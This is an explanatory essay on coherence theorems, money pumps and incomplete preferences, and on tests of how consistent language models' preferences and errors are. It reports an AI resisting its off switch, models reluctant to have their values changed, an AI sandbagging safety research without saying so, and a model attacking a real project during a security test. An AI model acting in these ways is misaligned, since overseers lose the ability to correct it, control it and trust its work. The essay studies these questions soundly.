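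A trader can try to exploit the gap. Suppose an AI owns the egg and can't rank it against the album, even with a $100 charge attached to the egg. The trader offers the album for the egg, and the AI may accept because it doesn't prefer the egg. The trader then offers the egg back for the album plus $100. The AI may accept this too, which would leave it with its original egg and $100 less.

Thornley's answer is a rule that the AI never chooses an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. The AI turned down the egg when it took the album. It likes the egg with the bill less than the egg alone, so it refuses the second trade and keeps the album. It has lost nothing by its own standards, because it never ranked the album below the egg.

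Following the rule never requires the AI to act against its preferences, provided that its preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it thinks ahead. The rule could force a bad choice only if the AI had to reject an option Y, because Y is worse than an option X that it had turned down earlier, and accept Z, which is worse than Y. Since its preferences are transitive, Z would also be worse than X. An AI that thought ahead would have seen that both Y and Z were worse than X, and would have taken X when it was available.

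In his 2022 book of money-pump arguments, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson assumes completeness when he argues for transitivity, independence and continuity. If an AI's preferences can have gaps, his arguments don't show that it must meet those three axioms either.

### Replies to Thornley

Yudkowsky replied with his own money pump. He said that if you have no preference between two goods, he would swap them in whichever direction helped him take your money, and he didn't expect you to object. He added that this and the complete class theorem together give at least one coherence theorem. Thornley answered that an agent following the rule would object to exactly the swaps Yudkowsky needs.

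Yudkowsky also compared Thornley's agent to a rock, which escapes the theorem because it has no preferences. He asked for an example of something that steers the future powerfully, doesn't look like an expected utility maximiser, and doesn't follow a dominated strategy. This request is a better challenge than the money pump. Thornley has shown that such an agent is logically possible, which is enough to defeat a supposed theorem, but he hasn't shown that gaps in preferences would survive in a highly capable AI. When another critic asked for a realistic case, Thornley said he was working on it.

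Gustafsson objected that the AI has no reason to care about an option it no longer has. By the time of the second trade the egg is gone, and the AI doesn't prefer the album to the egg with the bill. Thornley was willing to grant this, but he was predicting what an AI might do, while Gustafsson's book is about what a rational agent should do. Thornley's answer seems good, since a developer could train an AI to follow the rule whether or not philosophers approve of it. An AI with a good memory would also find the rule easier to follow than a person would.

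Another worry is that the rule gradually fills in the gaps in the AI's preferences. Once the AI has given up the egg, it acts as though it prefers the album to the egg plus a dollar. Thornley agreed that an AI could end up acting as though its preferences were complete, but only after it had turned down a wide enough range of options, which might take a very long time or never happen. Until then, an observer who knows a little about what the AI wants could detect a gap. If the AI willingly swaps an egg for an album but then refuses to swap the album for an egg plus a dollar, it can't have been indifferent between the egg and the album.

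Uncertainty about future offers causes more trouble. *Why Not Subagents?* describes an agent that keeps anchovy pizza when it has anchovy and mushroom when it has mushroom, and accepts that this needn't be a dominated strategy. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, has analysed such agents as groups of smaller agents. Imagine a committee of two, each with a veto. A coin toss will decide which of two trades the committee gets to consider. Heads brings a trade worth 3 to the first member and −1 to the second, and tails brings the reverse. If each member vetoes the trade that hurts them, both get nothing. If they agree beforehand to accept either trade, each can expect

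0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × (−1) = 1.

Both members are better off with the deal, but a committee that sticks to it acts just like an agent that maximises the sum of the two members' utilities.

Thornley points out that chance can leave any agent with less than it might have had, even one with complete preferences. But this doesn't fully answer the example, because both members gain from the deal before anyone tosses the coin. The committee could still have gaps in its preferences, since nothing forces it to weight its members equally, and Sami Petersen has argued that agents with incomplete preferences needn't be vulnerable. But the more such deals the committee makes in advance, the harder it is to distinguish from a maximiser.

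Shah and Thornley agree about what the complete class theorem proves, but Shah considers it harmless that people forget to mention its assumptions. Thornley disagrees because those assumptions include completeness and transitivity, which are a large part of what the argument was supposed to establish. He also thinks the mistake matters in practice. Researchers who believed that gaps in an AI's preferences make it exploitable had little reason to try building one with gaps, and he thinks such an AI might let people shut it down. Omohundro's chess robot disabled its off switch because it ranked a long career above a short one. If it couldn't rank the two, it would have less reason to give up even one day's play to get the longer career.

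Thornley accepts that ordinary training might produce expected utility maximisers anyway, for reasons unrelated to money pumps, and that an AI with gaps in its preferences could still be dangerous.

### Any behaviour maximises something

Shah separately objects that any behaviour maximises some utility function, so knowing only that an AI maximises one doesn't help you predict what it will do. For example, a robot that lies on the floor and twitches is a perfect expected utility maximiser if its utility function assigns 1 to the exact history of the world in which it makes those twitches and 0 to every other history. This objection would apply even if Thornley were wrong.

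The pizza AI's behaviour can be reconciled with maximising expected utility just as easily. It may like pineapple best at noon, onion a second later and mushroom a second after that, and value each swap at more than the cent it pays. Similarly, we don't call it a money pump when a person pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home, even though they have spent money to end up where they started.

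The obvious fix, allowing preferences only about how things are at a given moment, would exclude many ordinary goals that, as Ngo has pointed out, are about whole histories. Someone might want to write a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years, and no single moment would show whether they had succeeded.

One of Yudkowsky's defenders suggested treating two histories as different only if somebody who builds or selects AI might care about the difference. Nobody cares about the exact pattern of a robot's twitches, so the twitching robot would no longer count as maximising anything. Shah responds that this kind of restriction makes the argument depend on facts about what people want from AI. If a forecaster has those facts, the coherence theorems don't add much.

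Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts that coherence rules out no behaviour, but objects that forecasters deal in probabilities, and an argument can make some kinds of behaviour much more likely without making any impossible. Grace also thinks Shah's utility functions describe an agent only from the outside. For example, two couples might be sitting in parked cars, one enjoying the view and the other arguing about whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Neither car is moving, but you would expect the second to drive off eventually.

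Grace's more realistic example is an assistant that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 a week for something no better than the $5 membership. You could invent a utility function that assigns high value to this sequence. But if the assistant's only goal is for its owner to have money and a good membership, it has a reason to change, and anyone who can retrain it has a reason to do so.

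Grace guesses that an AI with inconsistent preferences would become a more consistent version of itself. An AI that sometimes trades 10 blue balls for a red one, and sometimes refuses to give up a red one for 15, might settle on an exchange rate of 12. It probably wouldn't start caring about the exact order of its trades. It would also stop undoing its own work, and so push harder towards whatever it wants. This would make it more goal-directed in the ordinary sense, which is the sense that matters to people worried about AI.

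This seems like the right reply to Shah, but it supports a much weaker conclusion than the original argument. Grace doesn't know how strong the pressure is, and notes that it hasn't made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), also mainly by Grace, lists four conditions for an agent to reform itself. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency, which may be hard if the conflict is spread across many preferences. The likely loss must be large enough to bother about. The agent must want to fix its preferences, rather than decide that losing the money was fine, and it must be able to change them. The assistant at the gym might not meet any of these conditions.

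### Whether an AI would bother

Adam Bales, then a philosopher at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, rejects both premises of this argument and agrees with Shah that its conclusion is empty unless we know something about the AI's goals. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) points out that no money pump supports the continuity axiom. Suppose an AI thinks some disaster is so bad that it will always pay a cent to avoid any risk of it, whether the risk is 10% or one in a trillion. This preference violates continuity and looks strange, but there is no series of trades on which the AI is certain to lose. Bales thinks the problem with completeness is less serious than Thornley does, and suspects that a money pump for completeness works if the aim is only to model how AI behaves.

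He spends more time on the second step, the claim that advanced AI won't be exploitable. Company boards face fierce competition, yet many of them decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences even if every director is consistent. Suppose three directors rank three plans like this:

| Director | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Sell the firm | Expand | Cut prices |
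| Bob | Expand | Cut prices | Sell the firm |
| Carol | Cut prices | Sell the firm | Expand |

A three-member board can prefer selling to expanding, expanding to cutting prices, and cutting prices to selling, each by two votes to one. Companies still vote, presumably because people rarely exploit such cycles or because voting has other advantages. A firm run by thousands of AI copies that settled their disagreements by vote could have the same problem.

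To exploit an agent's cyclic preferences, someone must know about them, want to profit from them and have the right things to trade. Most real exploitation doesn't depend on such cycles. Fraudsters lie, investors know more than the people they trade with, and powerful countries make threats. A perfectly coherent AI would still be vulnerable to all of these, so its developers might do better to teach it to recognise fraud such as forged invoices than to search its preferences for cycles.

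Making an AI coherent also takes effort and computation that could go into other abilities. And an AI with circular preferences might not want a coherent successor. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. To make its successor consistent, it has to drop one of these preferences, perhaps by making the successor prefer A to C. The successor will then give up resources to swap C for A, which the first AI considers a change for the worse.

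More intelligence might even make coherence harder. Bales cites evidence that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than humans do. A mind that draws finer distinctions has more preferences to keep consistent. He doesn't treat this as decisive, but it weakens the assumption that more intelligent AI will automatically be more consistent.

Bales finds a weaker claim more plausible, that the threat of exploitation will push AI towards acting like an expected utility maximiser mostly in situations that it meets often and where someone might actually take advantage of it. He suggests using several models of AI side by side, including game theory and looser ideas of goal-directedness.

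### "Sufficiently optimized"

Yudkowsky's own claim is more careful than the three-step argument. He argues on Arbital that "sufficiently optimized" agents will appear coherent to humans, meaning agents that have been through pressures strong and general enough to remove any behaviour that is clearly worse than an easily found alternative. The pressure could come from training, from programmers or from the agent's own efforts to improve, and it doesn't have to involve decision theory. If an AI pays $50 for a taxi from Berkeley to San Francisco, $50 to go on to San Jose and $50 to return to Berkeley, someone can spot the waste just by noticing the $150 bill.

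The claim is also relative to an observer, like Yudkowsky's idea of efficiency. If people can predict a large and damaging inconsistency, a more capable AI can also find and remove it. Many inconsistencies may remain that are too subtle for people to see. In that case, Yudkowsky thinks people should reason about the AI as if it were coherent.

Arbital lists several exceptions. An inconsistency that does no damage might not be worth even a little computing power to fix. Developers might get a powerful AI by running known algorithms on an enormous number of chips, while preventing it from improving itself or building other agents. There might also be a better way to make decisions that nobody has discovered. On a related Arbital page, Yudkowsky gave a 75% probability that any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity's survival would have undergone strong, general optimisation.

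Shah found the condition hard to interpret. He would have put the figure above 95% on his own reading, since nobody creates a powerful AI by accident. But Yudkowsky's example of something not highly optimised was a system built from known algorithms, and many known algorithms are already extremely well optimised for their tasks.

How general the training is probably matters more than how strong it is. Suppose training scores an AI on one job at a time, and the AI pays $80 to save an hour of an engineer's time in one job but refuses to pay $50 to save the same engineer an hour in another. Both jobs might get good scores, and only someone who compared them would notice the waste. Extremely strong training of this kind could leave the inconsistency in place, while fairly weak training that scored the whole company's results might remove it.

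### The best program for a limited machine

Perfect coherence takes more computation than any real machine has. If an outcome has just 30 features that can each be present or absent, there are more than a billion possible outcomes to rank. Even a very good reasoner can look inconsistent. In an example from Arbital, an AI might put the chance that a theorem is true at 30%, but the chance that both the theorem and a certain helpful lemma are true at 45%, because the lemma has shown it how a proof could go. The AI has reasoned sensibly, even though two statements can't be more likely to be true together than one of them is alone.

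The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed a different ideal for such machines, called bounded optimality. An ideal agent takes the best action, while a bounded-optimal agent runs the best program that its machine can run. If V(q) is the expected utility of running program q on machine M in a given environment, the agent runs

q* = the program with the highest V(q), out of all those that M can run.

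V(q) already accounts for the time spent thinking, because a slow program acts late. Resource rationality, the standard that Griffiths and his colleagues use for human minds, relies on much the same idea.

Suppose a company's AI handles refund requests. A full analysis takes ten seconds and saves the company $10 per request on average. A rule of thumb takes one second and saves $9. If requests never stop coming, then in an hour the machine can save

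360 × $10 = $3,600 with the full analysis, or

3,600 × $9 = $32,400 with the rule of thumb.

The worse method for each request is much the better program for the machine.

A sensible shortcut can also create a money pump. Suppose the AI chooses between two suppliers by taking the better quality if their prices are within $5 of each other, and the cheaper one otherwise. Supplier P charges $100 for poor quality, Q charges $104 for decent quality, and R charges $108 for excellent quality. The AI prefers Q to P and R to Q, because each pair is only $4 apart, but it prefers P to R, because P is $8 cheaper. These preferences are circular, so a trader could charge the AI a cent for each swap from P to Q, Q to R, and R back to P, then repeat the cycle.

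The AI could give every supplier a single overall score, which would remove the cycle, but it would then have to work out what quality is worth for each product it buys. It might take less work to keep the quick rule and add a second one that stops the AI from trading when it is about to pay for a supplier it has already left. This would remove the trader's profit, but an observer who asked the AI to compare the suppliers in pairs would still find the cycle in its preferences.

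This keeps part of the ideal-agent model, since the best program is still the one with the highest expected utility. A forecaster could expect an AI to be fairly coherent about large, repeated decisions, where mistakes do more harm, and less so about small or unfamiliar ones. A faster machine might make some shortcuts unnecessary. If the company's AI ran 1,000 times as fast but still had only 3,600 refund requests an hour, it could give each one the full analysis and save $36,000. But if the company also gave it 1,000 times as many requests, it could do no more computation on each than before, and the rule of thumb would still be the better program.

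## How consistent current AI systems are in tests

If AI becomes more like an ideal agent as it grows more capable, larger models should be more consistent than smaller ones. Some researchers have tested this by giving a model the same task many times and checking whether it makes the same mistakes. Others have offered models thousands of choices and checked whether one set of utilities could explain everything they chose. A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on the other.

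### Mistakes that repeat and mistakes that vary

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) ask how very capable AI will fail. An AI that competently pursues the wrong goal should fail in much the same way every time, while the failures of a "hot mess" should vary and would look more like industrial accidents. Their example is an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, so the reactor melts down.

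To distinguish the two, they borrowed a formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one. Variance measures how much its separate answers scatter around that average. Their main measure is the share of the error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = variance ÷ error

Suppose an AI writes the same program many times, and each version has to pass ten tests. A pass scores 1 and a fail scores 0. The error is the average squared distance from a perfect score.

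| What the AI does | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the same five tests every time and always fails the other five | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0% |
| Passes each test half the time, at random | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| Passes each test 90% of the time, at random | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

The AIs in the top two rows fail equally often, but one has consistently misunderstood part of the job and the other is unreliable. The AI in the bottom row is the best programmer but has the highest error-incoherence, because the ratio depends on what kind of mistakes an AI makes, not how many.

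Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, all from 2025. The models answered multiple-choice questions on general knowledge and graduate-level science, repaired real software, and filled in a questionnaire on topics such as whether they would want to survive. They usually attempted each task at least 30 times.

The clearest result was that the longer a model reasoned, or the more actions it took, the more of its error came from variance. Harder questions take longer, so Hägele and colleagues also compared longer-than-median attempts at the same question with shorter ones. The longer attempts were about as accurate but had much higher error-incoherence. In one of the most extreme cases, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers almost every time it was asked a question about being disconnected.

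Larger Qwen3 models made fewer mistakes at every level of difficulty. As the models grew, their remaining mistakes became more consistent on easy questions but less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Bias fell at a similar rate on easy and hard questions, but variance fell much more slowly on the hard ones. For example, if a larger model cuts bias² from 0.3 to 0.1 and variance only from 0.3 to 0.2, its total error halves while its error-incoherence rises from 50% to 67%.

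Hägele and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As the networks got larger, they improved faster at aiming for the right point than at reaching it reliably. This might mean that AI tends to learn the right goal before it becomes good at pursuing it. But the largest network had only about 5 million parameters and was trained only on correct steps towards one goal, so the result is weak evidence about AI that learns from messy human feedback.

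Averaging several attempts, known as ensembling, makes errors more consistent. With o4-mini on the science questions, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts, while bias stayed the same. If a single attempt has a bias² of 0.1 and a variance of 0.3, error-incoherence is 75%. Averaging ten attempts cuts the variance to 0.03 and the error-incoherence to 23%. A company could average ten sales forecasts in this way, but not ten emails to a customer.

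The paper also includes a survey that Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the team, first published in 2023 in *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*. Four people listed AI models, living things, well-known humans and institutions, 60 in all. Five others ranked the list by intelligence, and another six ranked it by coherence. Those ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence.

Fifteen people's impressions are weak evidence, and the question about coherence combined several ideas, including whether a single fixed utility function could explain an entity's behaviour and whether the entity was "a hot mess of self-undermining behavior". A thermostat has one simple goal and Google has many, so people may well rank the thermostat as more coherent even if Google rarely undermines itself. One person who replied to Sohl-Dickstein suggested asking instead how much influence a system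 has on its surroundings.

### Whether variance says anything about goals

The most detailed criticism is RobertM's forum post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, which argues that the ratio has little to do with whether an AI pursues a goal. RobertM imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. It is almost never wrong, but nearly all of its error comes from variance, so it counts as extremely incoherent. If it pursued a harmful goal, its incoherence score would not make it any safer. A broken model that gives the same answer to everything would count as perfectly coherent.

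The programming example supports this. An AI that goes from passing each test half the time to passing it 90% of the time gets better at achieving its goal, and its error-incoherence rises from 50% to 90%.

Another reader pointed out that the best strategy in many games is partly random. A poker player who always bluffs with the same cards will lose to anyone who notices, so a perfect player would vary its play and could look incoherent on this measure. This is mostly not a problem for the paper's tasks, which have right answers, but it makes the results harder to apply to business or war, where an AI might have good reasons to be unpredictable.

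In reply, one member of the team agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and said "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. In the revised version of their blog post, Hägele and colleagues use the term "error incoherence" and describe its relationship with intelligence as inconsistent. Another member apologised for sloppy parts of the post but defended the paper, arguing that an AI that secretly pursued its own goal would keep producing the same unwanted outcome, which would count as bias. This member also argued that trends measured across models of different sizes have often held for much larger ones, and are a better guide to superintelligence than thought experiments.

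Earlier in the discussion, RobertM argued that a scheming AI could look incoherent and friendly for as long as anyone was measuring it. This seems right for most of these tests. An AI with a secret plan has no reason to reveal it when answering a chemistry question. If it keeps giving the same wrong answer, it has probably misunderstood the chemistry, so neither bias nor variance on such a test measures whether it is pursuing a wrong goal. The questionnaire about survival comes closer to measuring a model's goals, but it only records what the model says it would do.

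A more sympathetic reader of the paper offered a better argument for its relevance. Yudkowsky and others worry that AI will become very good at achieving things before it learns to want the right ones. Such an AI would know the best way to get what it wanted, so its failures should be fairly consistent. If capable AI fails in a different way each time, that is some evidence against this worry. The reader called this evidence extremely weak, which is fair, since the models tested were far less capable than the AI Yudkowsky has in mind.

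*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions the finding that models' answers vary more when they reason for longer. A short argument may lead to only one plausible answer to a question, while long arguments can lead to several. The questions themselves would then make longer attempts vary more, whichever model was answering. A company that wants reliable work still has reason to care about the pattern, but the experiment doesn't show that longer reasoning causes it.

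### Choices between outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied preferences instead of mistakes and reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 language models many pairs of these, each in both orders, and asked which outcome each model preferred.

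They then looked for utilities that would explain the answers. Their method gives each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², which allows for some inconsistency. The probability that the model picks x over y is

P = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ turns the gap into a probability using the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If x has an average utility of 2, y has an average utility of 1, and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should pick x about 84% of the time.

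The fitted utilities predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Circular preferences like the pizza AI's were also rarer in larger models. A model that chose by tossing a coin would have a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, while the largest models had one in less than 1%.

Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether models behave like expected utility maximisers. Larger models gave gambles a value closer to the probability-weighted average value of the possible results, even when they had to estimate the probabilities themselves. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was roughly the weighted average of the utilities of individual Democratic candidates winning. In another test, models answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with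 the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

Some of the preferences match the basic AI drives that Omohundro described. Larger models were less willing to have their values changed, although Mazeika and colleagues stress that this doesn't show current models actively resisting such changes. The results on power fit less well. Larger models were more opposed to gaining power by force, and models' moderate preference for other kinds of power didn't grow with capability. A supporter of the ideal-agent model could reply that developers train models to disapprove of seizing power, so the answers may only reflect that training.

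One result actually makes the models look more like people. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between $1,000 now and a larger sum later. The answers of GPT-4o closely fitted hyperbolic discounting, a pattern common in humans, in which a reward loses value quickly over the first few months of delay and more slowly after that. Suppose an AI divides the value of money by 1 + 0.3 × the number of months it has to wait. It would rather have $1,000 now than $1,200 in a month, which it values at

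$1,200 ÷ 1.3 = $923.

If both payments are a year further away, it prefers the $1,200:

$1,000 ÷ 4.6 = $217, and $1,200 ÷ 4.9 = $245.

An agent that discounts the future hyperbolically may plan to wait for a larger sum, then change its mind when the time comes. An ideal agent would stick to the plan unless it learned something new. Mazeika and colleagues take their results as a sign that large models care about the long term, but they also found that hyperbolic discounting fitted larger models better, so on this measure the more capable models were more like humans and less like ideal agents.

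### How well the preferences hold up

Utilities that fit a fixed list of choices are fairly easy to find. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether the preferences still made sense after small changes to the options. They took outcomes from the earlier experiment and wrote six variations of each, three better and three worse, to make a "ladder" of seven steps. They then compared every step of 100 ladders with 30 other outcomes. If a model prefers a charity feeding 1,000 people to some other outcome, it should also prefer the charity feeding 2,000 to that outcome. A model passed a comparison if it never became less likely to choose the ladder outcome as that outcome improved.

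On average, the models passed 59.5% of the time. They plainly knew which steps were better, because they picked the higher step 97% of the time when they compared two steps directly. Size didn't reliably help, as the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models show:

| Model, from smallest to largest | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 74% |
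| GPT-5.4 | 41% | 59% |

Time to reason helped all three, but it lowered GLM-4.5's result from 80% to 71%. Developers often train small models to copy larger ones, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of size.

The test is strict, because a single small dip on any of the seven steps counts as a failure. Most of the results very closely fitted a curve that only rises, so the models usually moved in the right direction. The test is also too lenient in one way, because a model passes if its answer never changes. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 80%, but its results stayed notably flat from the bottom of the ladders to the top, so some of its success may come from ignoring the improvements.

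Hägele and colleagues also found that letting a model reason for longer slightly reduced error-incoherence in most models. They did find less consistent errors in longer attempts, but this was when a model happened to reason for longer than it usually did on a question, which might just mean that the attempt was going badly.

The models in the ladder experiment were least consistent about religion and personal freedom, and most consistent about saving lives and species. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce disagreements in the writing they learned from. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested a similar idea in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* by asking seven open models to compare jokes, city populations, the half-lives of isotopes, and people whom a runaway car might kill.

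If a model's choices come from a single ranking with random noise of the usual kind, and it picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 60% of the time, it should pick A over C at least 70% of the time. The models broke this rule too often for chance to explain, even when the wording and order of the options stayed the same. For example, GPT-OSS 20B preferred to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

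In many cases, several rankings explained a model's choices better than one. Each ranking was consistent, but the model seemed to switch between them, which can produce cycles, just as a board's majority votes can. In the car dilemmas, the estimated number of rankings ranged from one for Gemma 4 31B to nearly five for DeepSeek-R1 14B. The estimate for answers from a large group of people was about 2.6.

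This fits the view that a language model contains many characters, but doesn't prove it. The small model OLMo 3 7B also needed nearly five rankings to explain its answers about which city was larger. That question has a correct answer and involves no values, so patchy knowledge can evidently produce the same pattern.

Mazeika and colleagues could still be right that cycles are rare overall. Their list mixed trivial outcomes with very serious ones, and even an inconsistent model can rank a war as worse than losing a parrot. Cycles are more likely when the options are close, as they are in the car dilemmas. The models Chawla and colleagues tested were also much smaller than the leading ones.

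Two other experiments suggest that how consistent models appear depends on what researchers ask them. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) reports that no single utility function could faithfully reproduce six models' numerical judgments of a person's preferences among flights, apartments and hotels, though the models were interpreting someone else's preferences rather than expressing their own. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that models traded risk against return much as a textbook rational agent would, but treats this as separate from whether economically irrelevant details affected their choices.

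### Tests from economics

Economists have long had tests of whether any consistent set of beliefs and preferences could explain a person's choices. In *Revealed Rationality*, the MIT economist Andrews (2026) proposes using three of these tests on AI. He describes them and proves some results about how to score them, but doesn't run them on any model.

The simplest test is about probabilities. Suppose an AI gives a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and a 50% chance of no rain. It should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. Together the tickets cost $1.10 but will be worth exactly $1 whether or not it rains, so the AI is certain to lose 10 cents. The test measures the largest guaranteed loss that any set of bets can produce, relative to the size of the bets. Here, the loss is 5 cents per $1 ticket. If no set of bets guarantees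 a loss, the AI's probabilities are consistent.

The next test is about spending. Suppose an AI has $10 a day to spend on tea and coffee.

| | Price of tea | Price of coffee | What the AI buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Monday** | $1 | $2 | 2 teas and 4 coffees |
| **Tuesday** | $2 | $1 | 4 teas and 2 coffees |

On Monday, the AI could have bought Tuesday's drinks for $8, and on Tuesday it could have bought Monday's drinks for $8, so each day it seems to prefer the drinks it chose that day. No fixed utility function in which more drinks are better can explain both choices. Economists score such inconsistency by how far they would have to shrink the budgets to make the contradiction disappear. The score here is 0.8, and a fully consistent shopper would score 1.

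In the third test, the AI divides money between investments that pay out in different circumstances, such as a boom or a recession. It passes if one set of beliefs and one utility function for money could explain all its choices. The utility function must not favour taking risks for their own sake. This test comes closest to checking whether an AI maximises expected utility, but Andrews knows of no one who has used it on language models.

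These tests are more thorough than looking for a few cycles, because if an AI passes one, the same choices contain no evidence that it breaks that standard of rationality. The tests also don't require anyone to know the right answers, so researchers can generate as many questions as they like.

The results Andrews reviews are mixed. Chen, Liu, Shan and Zhong gave GPT-3.5 spending decisions in 2023, and its average consistency scores were above 0.997, higher than people's. But each decision involved only two goods, which gave the model few chances to contradict itself. Tak and colleagues found in 2026 that language models often violated the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, though they did better with more reasoning. Yamin and colleagues found that models' stated probabilities didn't fully explain their decisions. Mazeika and colleagues claim that coherence emerges in larger models, but Andrews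 calls this claim "contested".

Andrews also wants developers to use the scores in training to penalise inconsistency. If they did, later tests would be weaker evidence on whether models become more consistent simply by becoming more capable, because developers would have trained for consistency directly. This training might also make an AI consistent in pursuing something terrible. In the experiment by Mazeika and colleagues, GPT-4o's choices implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American ones, which presumably nobody at OpenAI intended.

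### From preferences to actions

An ideal agent's preferences affect what it does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether this is true of language models. They first fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and the utilities predicted other choices with 94% accuracy. They then asked the models to write essays, grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. The prompt said that if the model's entry won, a sponsor would pay for a particular outcome, which the model had ranked high in some cases and low in others. A panel of other AI models, which were not told about the prize, judged the entries.

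| Comparison | How often the first entry won |
|---|---|
| Highly ranked prize against low-ranked prize | 51% |
| Extra instruction to try hard against no such instruction | 77% |
| Calling the model "world-class" against calling it "skilled" | 61% |
| Harmful prize against no prize | 41% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. The models did better work when told to try hard, but not when good work could win them an outcome they claimed to prefer. Disbelief in the sponsor doesn't easily explain this, because the harmful prizes were just as imaginary and still made the work worse.

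This is a problem for the ideal-agent model, at least as a description of these systems. An agent that maximised the fitted utilities would try harder for the prizes it ranked highly. These models seem to have responded instead to instructions, flattering descriptions and signs of harm. Zhou and Ackerman chose harmful causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so the models' worse work may be a weaker form of refusal.

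OpenAI reported a similar result in November 2026, outside this kind of experiment. One of its models did worse work on some safety research without saying so, and the drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the research. Someone using the fast-human model could have expected this, since employees who object to a project sometimes do it badly instead of refusing. The theory that models take on human-like characters also explains it well, because a character with a conscience might do the same.

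The ideal-agent model can also explain this behaviour. An AI whose goals were threatened by the research would have a reason to sabotage it and hide the sabotage. This explanation assumes that the AI cares about the results, which researchers could test by telling the AI that another team will complete the same work whatever it does. An ideal agent that cared only about the results would then have nothing to gain from doing the work badly, though a reluctant employee might still do it badly out of distaste.

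The UK AI Security Institute investigated a case in which a model didn't act on its own ethical judgement. During a security test, the model attacked a real software project, but when researchers separately asked it about such attacks, it often said they would be harmful. People also do things at work that they would condemn in the abstract, especially when absorbed in a task, so the behaviour is again easy to explain with the fast-human model. The behaviour is harder to explain if the AI has a single stable character, unless the test brought out a different character from the one that answered the questions.

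A supporter of the ideal-agent model could see this behaviour as consistent. An AI can know that people consider an action harmful without having the goal of avoiding it, just as Omohundro's chess robot could understand that its owner wanted to switch it off and still resist. If the AI's goal was to complete its task, and an attack seemed the best way to do that, then it behaved as the ideal-agent model predicts. Yudkowsky and Omohundro had warned about this kind of behaviour for years, whereas someone picturing a conscientious professional would probably have expected the AI to stop.

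But a model that habitually attacks whatever it finds in security exercises would behave the same way. One way to tell the difference would be to give the model a harmless method that works better than the attack. An ideal agent would switch to it immediately, while a model acting from habit might keep attacking.

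## What each model predicts about bargaining, conflict and cooperation

An AI's choices are harder to predict when their results also depend on what another party does, such as another copy of the AI, a government that wants the same chips, or an owner who can switch the AI off.

### Copies of one AI

Suppose the company puts one copy of its AI in charge of sales and another in charge of legal work. In the fast-human model, the two start out as the same person, but after a year of subjective time, one cares mostly about closing deals and the other about avoiding lawsuits. They argue much as human colleagues would.

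*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) argues that emulations could avoid much of this by forming superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for shared aims. The group would save an emulation at its most productive moment, start a fresh copy for each short job, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman suggests this could multiply output severalfold on jobs that take less than an hour. It could also keep the copies loyal, because the group can test one saved mind exhaustively, including in staged situations, and replace each working copy with a fresh one before its experiences change its values.

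Most people would hate to live like this, but firms would need only a few who didn't. In a survey that Shulman cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that you would survive if a machine destroyed your body and built an exact copy elsewhere. Someone who believes that might consider deletion no worse than forgetting an evening. Groups with such members could undercut everyone else. In a 2010 seminar, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, Shulman extended the argument to AI programs in general.

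Hanson objected in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, that shared values have proved hard to maintain on a large scale, both in evolution and in human organisations. Loyalty is strong within a team but much weaker across a nation. He also thinks ordinary contracts would provide most of the benefits of shared values. For example, an emulation could agree before being copied that the copy's life will end when it can no longer pay for its hardware.

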